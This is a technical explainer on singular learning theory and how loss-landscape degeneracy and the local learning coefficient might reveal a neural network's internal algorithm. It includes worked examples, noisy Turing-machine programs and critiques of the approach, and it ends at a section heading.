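# Using the geometry of the loss landscape to interpret neural network internals, and the limits of that approach

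## Loss landscapes, flat directions and internal structure

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. When the architecture and data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. The loss landscape is the graph of this function, a surface over a space with one dimension per weight, which means billions of dimensions for a large language model. Researchers have long studied this surface to explain why training succeeds and why trained networks perform well on new data. In a newer research programme, researchers hold that the shape of the surface around a trained network reflects the algorithm the network runs, and they try to recover the algorithm by measuring that shape. Much of their work rests on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed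 for statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same outputs.

### From one example to a landscape

The loss on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ measures how far the network's output at weights $w$ is from $y$. When the output is a number, the loss is usually the squared difference. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The empirical loss is the average over the examples in a dataset, while the average or population loss, $L(w)$, is the average over the distribution those examples come from. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the geometry of the population loss is what matters to the theory. Nobody can compute this loss exactly for real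 text, so experiments estimate it from a large sample.

A network with two weights is enough to show most of what follows. Let its output be $a \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, where ReLU is the common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the input is $1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise, and that the correct answers are $6$ and $0$. For positive $w$ the network is always right about the input $-1$, because the ReLU outputs zero there. On the input $1$ it outputs $aw$. The average squared error is therefore

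$$L(a,w) = p\,(aw-6)^2 .$$

The loss is lowest along the curve $aw=6$. Its leading factor is 0.5 when $p=\tfrac12$, but the empirical loss on a sample of ten inputs containing seven $1$s has a leading factor of 0.7. At $p=0$ the whole surface is flat, and any $a$ with any positive $w$ gives zero loss.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) stress in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a loss landscape depends on the dataset as well as the loss function. The same network can therefore have different landscapes on different data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that uses this dependence to search for weight directions that a network needs on some inputs but not on others.

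### Curvature and degenerate directions

At a minimum $w^*$ the slope is zero, so a small step $\delta$ away from it changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue of $H$ measures the curvature along its eigenvector. The loss rises steeply in directions with large eigenvalues and has no curvature in directions where the eigenvalue is zero.

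In the two-weight network with $p=\tfrac12$, at the minimum $a=2$, $w=3$, the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6\\ 6 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 13 along the direction $(3,2)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(2,-3)$. The latter is a degenerate direction, a direction of weight change that leaves the loss unchanged, either exactly or up to second order. The qualification matters even here. A straight step of size $t$ along $(2,-3)$ raises the loss by $18t^4$, which the second derivatives cannot register, whereas a path that bends with the curve $aw=6$ keeps the loss at exactly zero.

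Flat directions are easy to count when the loss is a sum of squares. Murfet gives the example of a loss that sums the squares of eight out of ten variables. The other two variables can change without affecting the loss, so its minima form a plane. Counting is harder in real networks, where training often stops before it reaches a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a network that still makes errors can change its outputs while keeping the same average loss, by getting better on some inputs and worse on others. The network's function may therefore vary along a flat direction in the loss.

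Degeneracy has many origins, and three of them need only elementary algebra.

A ReLU neuron that never fires is the simplest example of how flat directions arise. If its input is below zero on all the data, its output is always zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. Its incoming weights can also change, as long as the neuron still never fires.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a new point in weight space but leaves the network's function unchanged. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) shows that if all neurons within each hidden layer differ, the number of equivalent points is the product of the factorials of the layer sizes. A single hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800. These points are separate, and swapping alone does not create a flat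 direction between them. A flat direction does exist when two neurons have identical incoming weights, because the rest of the network then receives only the sum of their contributions. One outgoing weight can increase while the other decreases by the same amount without changing the function.

Rescaling between two layers is what produced the curve $aw=6$. For any positive number $\alpha$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ cancels out. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list this among a family of symmetries that larger networks inherit from their parts. Each neuron has its own $\alpha$, so a layer of a thousand active ReLU neurons contributes a thousand exactly flat directions. (Sliding along them does alter the curvature in other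 directions.)

Every ReLU network can be rescaled, whatever it has learned, so this symmetry carries no information about the solution. Murfet calls such symmetries boring. Silent and duplicated neurons depend on the weights found by training, so the degeneracy they cause can differ between two networks of the same architecture. This variable part is of more interest for interpretability because it might reflect an algorithm.

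### Regular and singular models

Statisticians have a sharper vocabulary for the same facts. They treat a network as a model that assigns a probability $p(y\mid x,w)$ to each answer, and they measure how strongly those probabilities respond to small weight changes with the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log p(y\mid x,w)\,\nabla_w \log p(y\mid x,w)^{\top}\right].$$

Where the model matches the data distribution exactly, and the loss is minus the log-probability, this matrix equals the Hessian of the average loss.

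Murfet, Wei and colleagues follow Watanabe's definitions in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020). A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive-definite. The second condition means that every small step in weight space changes the predictions. Fitting a straight line to noisy points is regular because any change of slope or intercept gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular. Permuting hidden units breaks only the one-to-one condition, since isolated copies leave the Fisher matrix intact, while rescaling breaks both. Some authors instead define singularity at each point, as in *The Loss Kernel* (2025), where a model is singular at $w$ when the Fisher matrix is not positive-definite there. Neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular under either definition, and Murfet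 and colleagues verify that the matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting for feedforward ReLU networks.

Much of textbook statistics assumes regularity. In one standard result, the plausible parameter values concentrate in a bell-shaped distribution around a single best point as data accumulate. A common approximation divides by the determinant of the Hessian, which is zero in a singular model. *Dead Directions* (2026) contrasts the best fit of a small classical model, an isolated point where moving in any direction makes the fit worse, with an overparameterised network, which has a whole set of exact fits along which the Fisher matrix loses rank.

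The set of weights that fit the data exactly need not be a smooth curve or surface. If we remove the ReLU from the two-weight network and the correct answer is always zero, the loss is $(aw)^2$, which is zero on the lines $a=0$ and $w=0$. At the origin, where these lines cross, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Every entry of the Hessian is zero there, so it doesn't distinguish the flat directions from the diagonal, along which the loss rises as a fourth power. Such crossings are the singularities that singular learning theory studies. If the exact fits always formed smooth surfaces, we could set the flat directions aside and apply ordinary statistics to the remaining ones.

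### A cloud around the trained network

Singular learning theory works with probability distributions over weights rather than derivatives at one point. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior gives each weight setting a probability given the data, with higher probabilities for settings that fit better. The local posterior restricts this distribution to the neighbourhood of one trained network. It is like a cloud of weight settings around the trained one, dense where the loss is low and thin where it is high. The cloud shrinks with more data or a stricter tolerance for error.

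For a regular model, the cloud is an ellipsoid that shrinks in every direction. For the two-weight network, it is a curved ridge that follows $aw=6$, narrow across the curve and long along it. The cloud's width in a given direction shows how far the weights can move that way before the fit gets worse, even where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance and the Hessian is zero. Researchers sample from the cloud with a noisy form of gradient descent, and most measurements in this field are averages over such samples.

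Ordinary training moves a single weight setting downhill rather than drawing from the posterior. Murfet acknowledged to Filan that there is no rigorous argument that predictions about Bayesian learning also hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. He treats the resemblance between the two as a hypothesis to test in experiments. Probing a trained network with the cloud requires only a working sampler, not this hypothesis.

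### What interpretability asks of a network

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned and what inside it produces its behaviour. Outputs alone can't show this, because two models can agree on every test and still run very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers therefore try to identify the network's working parts, what each part computes, and which inputs activate it. The answers should help predict what the network will do on untested inputs. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies internal computations, researchers also expect causal evidence that removing or altering a part changes the behaviour in the way its supposed function implies.

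Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and its parts read from these vectors and add to them. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. An attention head carries information between positions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each position draws on itself and earlier positions, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In the methods below, a component is any chosen subset of the weights, such as the four matrices of one head.

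Attention heads also have large degeneracies. The query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. A head of dimension 64 therefore has 64 × 64, or 4,096, exactly flat directions from this source, and the value and output matrices have a similar degeneracy. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that individual weights and activations give an obscured view of a network's computation, and that a good description should not depend on arbitrary choices such as which matrix is inserted.

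A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Ursula Brandt" and repeats "Ursula" some paragraphs later. One attention head has already marked each position with the token that preceded it. At the second "Ursula", another head attends mostly to the position marked "Ursula", which holds "Brandt", and copies that token as the prediction. The circuit works for names the model has never seen, because it depends only on the repetition.

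Single neurons often make poor units for this kind of analysis, since many respond to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular answer. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as $h\approx Dz$, where $z$ is a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each column of $D$ is a learned feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of $z$:

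$$\lVert h-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The method has extracted millions of features from large models, although Barez and colleagues caution that many may play no causal part in the computation. An SAE decomposes a network's activations on given inputs and does not use the loss landscape. Landscape methods start from the weights and examine how the loss changes when the weights change.

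### From flat minima to Resolution

The idea that flatness is informative dates from the 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp (1993) and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) connected flat minima with generalisation, meaning good performance on data outside the training set. Weights in a flat region can be specified with little precision, so the network has a short description and is simple in that sense. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's version compares the volume of weights with tolerable error to a standard volume. Murfet and colleagues later showed that this argument fails for neural networks when some directions are exactly flat, because curvature alone no longer determines the result, which also depends on how much error one chooses to tolerate.

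Watanabe's 2009 monograph, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, uses algebraic geometry to explain how singularities in the set of best weights govern the generalisation error of a Bayesian learner. Deep learning researchers took little notice, and Murfet and his co-authors presented their 2020 paper as an invitation to the subject.

The move into AI safety came three years later. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 22 October 2023) introduced a research organisation devoted to singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

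In June 2026, Timaeus researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new nonprofit, Sequent. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*. Two weeks after the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and a founder of the nonprofit, announced that it would be renamed Resolution because a formal verification startup was already using the name Sequent. The founding team includes Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus. Singular learning theory is now one of several research areas, including game theory and methods for supervising systems more capable than their overseers. Resolution expects the theory to show when and how to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder has committed $108 million, with another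 $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs.

Irving explained that the new name also alludes to resolution of singularities, a technique for rewriting a singular shape in coordinates where it becomes smooth. Watanabe's theory depends on this technique. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such a rewriting exists, but *Dead Directions* notes that it is not practical to compute for the loss landscape of a typical neural network.

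## Why an algorithm should leave a trace in the loss around it

Weights are parts of an algorithm, so a small change to one weight slightly changes one step of the computation. Many such changes do not affect the output because they alter something the network does not use. Others affect it, but a second change elsewhere can cancel the effect, as in rescaling. How the parts work together determines which changes are harmless and which cancel. These changes make up the flat directions of the loss, so the shape of the loss around a trained network should carry information about how its parts fit together.

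This reasoning supports the weak claim that internal structure affects geometry. The strong claim, that researchers can recover the structure from the geometry, also requires that different structures seldom produce the same shape and that someone knows how to translate a shape into a description of parts. A factory's electricity bill depends on what the factory makes, but nobody could work out the product from the bill alone. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory as a way to relate data to the structures inside models, and that aim requires at least part of the strong claim.

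### Programs with unreliable instructions

Both claims are hard to check on a language model, because nobody knows its whole algorithm. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study Turing machines instead. A Turing machine is a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. For each combination of current symbol and internal state, a rule specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine by consulting a copy of that machine's rule table, called its code.

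Codes are discrete, so they have no slope or curvature. Murfet and Troiani place them in a continuous space by making the instructions unreliable. In a noisy code, each entry is a probability distribution over the values it could take, and the universal machine draws a new sample each time it reads that entry. An ordinary code is the special case where every entry has its intended value with probability 1. The codes around it are slightly unreliable, and each has coordinates $w_1,\dots,w_d$, where $w_i$ is the probability of one particular misreading.

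The loss is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, as for a language model, with a little smoothing to avoid zero probabilities. Near a correct program, its excess over the minimum stays within constant multiples of a simpler function:

$$H(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,p(\text{wrong answer}\mid x,w)^2\,\right].$$

The loss and $H$ have the same flat directions to second order, although their curvatures in the remaining directions may differ.

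An error syndrome, a term borrowed from the theory of error-correcting codes, is a record of which readings went wrong during a run and how. The influence function $g_i(x)$ counts the error syndromes that contain a single error, of type $i$, and lead to a wrong answer on input $x$. One entry can have several chances to do damage, because the universal machine may consult it many times in a run. When misreadings are rare, the probability of a wrong answer is therefore about $\sum_i w_i\,g_i(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

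$$H(w)\approx\sum_{i,j}w_iw_j\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\right],\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\right]$$

at the correct program. Half the Hessian entry for $i$ and $j$ is large when the two misreadings do damage on the same inputs, and zero when they never do.

A direction with components $a_i$ is flat to second order exactly when $\sum_i a_i\,g_i(x)=0$ for every input. This happens when a single misreading is always harmless, or when the effects of several misreadings cancel in the right proportions. The number of curved directions equals the number of linearly independent influence functions, so a code has no flat directions when no entry's influence function is a linear combination of the others. Higher derivatives depend on runs with several errors.

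When a program branches, sending two kinds of input to two separate sets of rules, this formula gives a Hessian with a block of zeros. A misreading in one set cannot affect an input that the other set handles, so the product $g_i(x)\,g_j(x)$ is zero for every input when $i$ and $j$ belong to different sets.

### A machine that detects an A

Murfet and Troiani work through the example of a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. The machine starts on the first letter in the state "reject". If it reads a B, it moves right and stays in "reject". If it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stops moving. With three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states, its table has six rules, and each rule has five possible misreadings: two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves. The space of noisy codes around the machine therefore has 30 dimensions. The machine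 runs for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, all equally likely.

Twenty-four of the 30 misreadings never change the answer on their own. Some concern situations that do not arise, such as reading a blank in the "accept" state, and others change a symbol that the machine will not read again. The remaining six have these influence functions:

| Rule (symbol, state) | Misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
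|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | accepts instead of rejecting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | rejects instead of accepting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, accept | rejects instead of accepting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | accepts instead of rejecting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | stays instead of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | moves left instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

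The fifth row is twice the second, and the sixth equals the second. These two coincidences produce two more flat directions, each of which changes the rules for both A and B. The loss curves to second order along only four of the 30 directions.

The two combined directions come from rules that work together on a particular input. On the input BA, the machine has to step past the B and then accept at the A. If either rule fails, the chain breaks, and the output alone does not show which one failed. The flat directions therefore connect two such rules. The table also shows an instance of branching. The misreading in the third row does damage only on strings that begin with A, while the other five do damage only on strings that begin with B, so its Hessian entries with the other five are all zero and it forms one of the four curved directions by itself.

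The example has limits, some of which are noted in the paper. Moving along the combined directions would require a negative probability of misreading the rule for A, so no actual noisy code lies in those directions. Much of the other flatness comes from the short test, since a longer run on longer strings would use more of the rules. This flatness also holds only to second order. Suppose the machine reads an A and writes a B over it, then falls back to "reject" when it reads that B. Each error is harmless alone, but together they give a wrong answer on the input A.

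### Two algorithms for the same function

Programs that compute the same function can respond differently to errors. Suppose a program needs one bit and its code holds three copies of that bit, with small misreading probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. A program that reads only the first copy fails with probability $w_1$, so $H=w_1^2$. This is curved in one direction and exactly flat in the other two. A program that takes a majority vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which gives

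$$H\approx(w_1w_2+w_1w_3+w_2w_3)^2 .$$

Every second derivative of this function is zero at the origin. The loss stays at its minimum along each axis but rises as soon as two copies are unreliable at once. The codes with the lowest loss form three crossing lines, whereas for the program that reads one copy they form a plane. Both programs give the same answers when nothing goes wrong, but the geometry shows whether a program ignores a spare copy or uses it as a backup.

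Murfet and Troiani prove in general that if a program gives the right answer despite any $C$ errors from an allowed set of $d$ misreadings, then every Taylor term of $H$ of order lower than $2(C+1)$ vanishes. The local learning coefficient, which is lower for more degenerate solutions, is therefore at most $d/(2(C+1))$. The allowed set cannot include every misreading, because no program can correct an error in the last state it enters.

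Murfet and Troiani's comparison of two complete machines is less encouraging for the strong claim. The second machine for detecting an A, found by a random search over programs in earlier work, erases letters as it goes and moves left after finding an A. They introduce the same misreading into both machines, so that each sometimes stays in "reject" when it should accept. The influence function and the curvature are identical for both machines, so measuring in that direction alone can't tell them apart.

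Differences in geometry also affect which program a Bayesian learner prefers. When two programs are both correct, the posterior probability near each one depends on how many neighbouring codes also fit the data. The odds in favour of the program with the lower learning coefficient grow roughly as the number of data points raised to the difference between the two coefficients. Murfet and Troiani argue that, by the ordinary standards of Bayesian model selection, how a model computes its predictions matters as well as how good they are. They call this view structural Bayesianism.

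The learner need not favour redundancy. Among the codes near the program that reads one copy, the share that fail with probability below some small $\delta$ is of order $\delta$. For the majority vote, the share is of order $\delta^{3/2}$, which is smaller. The learner would therefore favour the program that ignores its spare copies. Murfet described this to Filan as a trade-off between short instructions and instructions that still work despite mistakes in execution.

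### Dependence on the encoding

The geometry of the loss around a program depends on the machine that runs it. In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani imagine a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result in a built-in table instead of carrying out the steps. Any structure inside the skipped part then has no effect on the geometry. They take this to mean that internal structure belongs to the running process and cannot be determined from the program's rule table alone.

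Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar guarantee for geometry, and they find it unclear what form one would take.

How noise is added also matters. They expect most ways of making codes continuous to yield a geometry with no deep connection to how the program works, because small movements in the space would not correspond to meaningful disturbances of the computation. They built their own version so that small movements do correspond to such disturbances.

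In that version, everything in the geometry is computationally meaningful in a formal sense, because every Taylor coefficient of $H$ comes from averages of error counts. Murfet and Troiani suspect that this claim is too strong, but they cannot settle the question because there is no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure". Their evidence consists of recognisable kinds of structure, such as branching and error correction, and the geometric pattern that each one produces. The strong claim can hold in examples like these, but nobody can state or prove it in general without a definition.

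### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network doesn't require a choice of universal machine, because its architecture fixes how each weight enters the computation. This rules out the look-up table trick. But nobody designed the weights so that small changes to them would correspond to meaningful changes to an algorithm.

The Hessian formula has a close relative for networks. When a network with output $f$ fits its data exactly under squared error, half the Hessian entry for two weights is

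$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\right].$$

In the two-weight network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ at $a=2$, $w=3$, the output's derivatives with respect to $a$ and $w$ are 3 and 2 on the input $1$, and both are zero on the input $-1$. If the two inputs are equally likely, the squared derivatives average 4.5 and 2, and the product of the two derivatives averages 3. These are half the corresponding Hessian entries of 9, 4 and 6. The argument about branching therefore still works, and the Hessian entry for two weights is zero if they never affect the output on the same input. Compensating changes are also easier to make than in the noisy codes, because a weight can move up as well as down.

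Other parts of the theory have no direct counterpart in neural networks. An entry in a noisy code can be wrong at one reading and right at the next, but a changed weight stays changed for every input and every position in a text, so counts of isolated errors have no simple equivalent in a network. The Hessian of a network that still makes errors also has a second term, which depends on those errors. Murfet told Filan that the Turing machine setting is not meant to be directly analogous to neural networks, and Murfet and Troiani offer the extension to networks as a hypothesis. Support for it has to come from experiments, such as those run in 2026 on small automata with known algorithms.

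### Counting functions instead

Ege Erdil (2023), in *My impression of singular learning theory*, doubts that singular geometry adds much to a simple count. Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible weight settings. Let $N(f)$ be the number that produce the function $f$. If noisy training visits each setting with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss, the chance of ending up with $f$ is proportional to

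$$N(f)\,e^{-\beta L(f)},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the learning rate. A simple function pins down only a few of the stored bits and leaves the others free, so it has many settings. In Erdil's view this already explains why training favours simple functions, and it needs no algebraic geometry.

A commenter answered with the model $f(x)=\theta_1\theta_2x$ and the loss $\theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, which has the same crossing lines as the two-weight network without its ReLU. All settings on the lines produce the same function, so counting by function cannot distinguish them. Under singular learning theory, the crossing point is more likely than the others. Erdil replied that a count at finite resolution would also make that point more likely, because many of its neighbours produce almost the same function. He then asked why anyone who wants to understand generalisation needs to know which setting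 is more likely.

The objection is fair for generalisation, but it does not affect the use of geometry for interpretability, which is about how one trained network computes its function. Two parameter settings can compute the same function in different ways, just as a program that takes a majority vote among copies differs from one that ignores the spare copies. Counting settings by function misses this difference.

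Erdil's doubt is a stronger objection to the idea that training is strongly drawn to singular points. In the commenter's example, the volume of settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ around an ordinary point on one of the lines and like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ around the crossing. The volume around the crossing is therefore larger only by a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

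### Does a degenerate solution generalise?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that the theory cannot explain why neural networks perform well on new data. How a learner generalises depends on which solutions it favours among those that fit the data. For a Bayesian learner, that preference comes from the prior over parameters and the map that assigns a function to each parameter setting, and Skalse says the theory abstracts away from both.

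His example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Both $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=x^4$ fit the single data point $(1,1)$. Most people would call the constant simpler. Skalse points out that the parameters can move in more directions without changing $x^4$, and concludes that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient. The learner would then favour complicated functions.

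The example needs a small correction. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five polynomial coefficients, a product of parameters that must stay near zero adds one half to the learning coefficient, exactly as a single parameter would. Both solutions then have a learning coefficient of 5/2, and only logarithmic terms favour $x^4$. In the model $\theta_1x^4+\theta_2^3$, however, $x^4$ does have the lower learning coefficient, at 2/3 compared with 1 for the constant. Murfet said in his reply that he was not sure which solution in the original example had the lower coefficient, but he accepted that some model of this kind would favour the function that looks more complicated. He explained that the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, not how complex a function is in itself.

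Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how models with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but that it was "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. At the time, he thought its value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the premise that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions, since the learning coefficient is calculated from that map. Both positions are partly right, because the theorems hold for a very wide range of maps, but the numbers in them differ from one map to another. An explanation of neural networks therefore requires the numbers for neural networks.

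Another commenter argued that the polynomial model is a poor stand-in for a neural network because its symmetries are the same everywhere. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a line made of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of these sliding joints, and the commenter expected conditional statements, loops and other building blocks of algorithms to leave similar traces in the loss. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but noted that one could construct a parameterisation for which it is false. Murfet and Troiani later made much the same point about encodings. On either account, the link between structure and geometry depends on the parameterisation, so researchers have to establish it for each one.

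Skalse raises a separate doubt about whether singular points dominate. The loss $\min(|x|,|y|)$ is zero on two crossing lines, like $x^2y^2$, but its low-loss region is a cross with arms of even width. A random walk in that region would spend little time near the centre. The theorems exclude this case because they assume an analytic loss, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks with ReLU activations do not satisfy that assumption either. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that the theory's approximations are exact only in the limit of infinite data. He argues that with finite data, the error for a large network could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. These problems weaken predictions about which solution a learner will find more than measurements of the loss around a trained network.

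### Two kinds of simplicity

A recent theorem connects the learning coefficient to the length of programs. The Solomonoff distribution $M$ gives each binary string a probability by adding up $2^{-\ell}$ over all the programs that print it, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. A string with a short program is therefore likely, and $-\log M$ serves as a measure of how long a description the string needs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, construct a single program that draws weights from a model's prior at ever finer resolution and uses them to generate data. For $n$ data points $X^n$ that meet the theory's conditions, this gives the bound

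$$-\log M(X^n)\le nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average loss of the best weights on the data, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that describes the same singularity in finer detail. The last term stays bounded as the amount of data grows and includes the length of the description of the model itself.

If a model fits well and has a low learning coefficient, the data must have a short description. But a short description does not imply that a model fitting the data has a low learning coefficient, because the bound is only an upper limit on the length of that description, and an unrelated program may describe the data far more briefly. In the repaired version of Skalse's example, the constant function has the higher learning coefficient, although a very short program can print its values.

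## Measuring flatness with the local learning coefficient

The models above have few enough parameters that their learning coefficients can be worked out by hand. A trained network has too many, so researchers estimate its coefficient by sampling weights near the trained ones. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) supplied the definition and the estimator that later work builds on.

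### Volume and tolerance

Let $w^*$ be a minimum of the average loss, and draw a ball around it that contains no weights with lower loss. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\varepsilon$. As the tolerance shrinks, this volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

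The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. When $m=1$, halving the tolerance divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$, so specifying weights with half the error takes $\lambda$ extra bits. A lower LLC means the volume shrinks more slowly.

Three losses on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 show the possibilities.

| Loss | Region with loss below $\varepsilon$ | Area | Area at $\varepsilon=0.0001$ | LLC | Multiplicity |
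|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.04 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | cross with tapering arms | $4\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$ | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

The last area is four times the area in the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, because the four quarters contribute equally. In that quarter, the condition is $w_1w_2<\sqrt\varepsilon$. If $w_1$ is below $\sqrt\varepsilon$, every $w_2$ up to 1 satisfies it, which gives an area of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For larger $w_1$, the height of the region is $\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1$, and integrating this from $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to 1 adds $\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

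In the first two examples, we can find the LLC by counting directions. Each direction with ordinary curvature adds 1/2 and each exactly flat direction adds 0, so a regular model with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$. Counting fails for the third loss, the pair of crossing lines described earlier, whose Hessian is zero at the origin. The Hessian at the origin is also zero for $w_1^2w_2^4$, which has an LLC of 1/4, and for a loss that is zero everywhere, which has an LLC of 0. The standard curvature formula, which gives a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$, therefore cannot distinguish these three losses.

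Resolution of singularities, the change of coordinates described earlier, handles every case in the same way. In suitable coordinates $u_j$, the excess loss becomes a product of powers $u_j^{2k_j}$, and the volume element acquires factors $u_j^{h_j}$. The LLC is then the smallest value of

$$\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it together. The third loss already has this form, with $k_1=k_2=1$ and $h_1=h_2=0$, so both coordinates give 1/2. For the first loss, substituting $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$ turns $w_1^2+w_2^2$ into $u^2(1+v^2)$ and the area element into $|u|\,du\,dv$, which gives $(1+1)/2=1$.

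Unlike curvature, the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-weight network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with its two inputs equally likely, the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is $a^2+w^2$. The settings $a=2$, $w=3$ and $a=6$, $w=1$ compute the same function and both have an LLC of 1/2, but the eigenvalue is 13 at the first and 37 at the second. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC is invariant in general. Near $w^*$, a smooth and invertible change of variables stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change $c$ but not the exponent.

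The size of the ball matters when minima with different local coefficients lie close together, because the coefficient of a region is the lowest local coefficient anywhere inside it. Measuring the LLC therefore involves choosing a radius, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out. Lau and colleagues' theory requires that no other minimum in the ball be more degenerate than $w^*$.

### Why the posterior favours a lower coefficient

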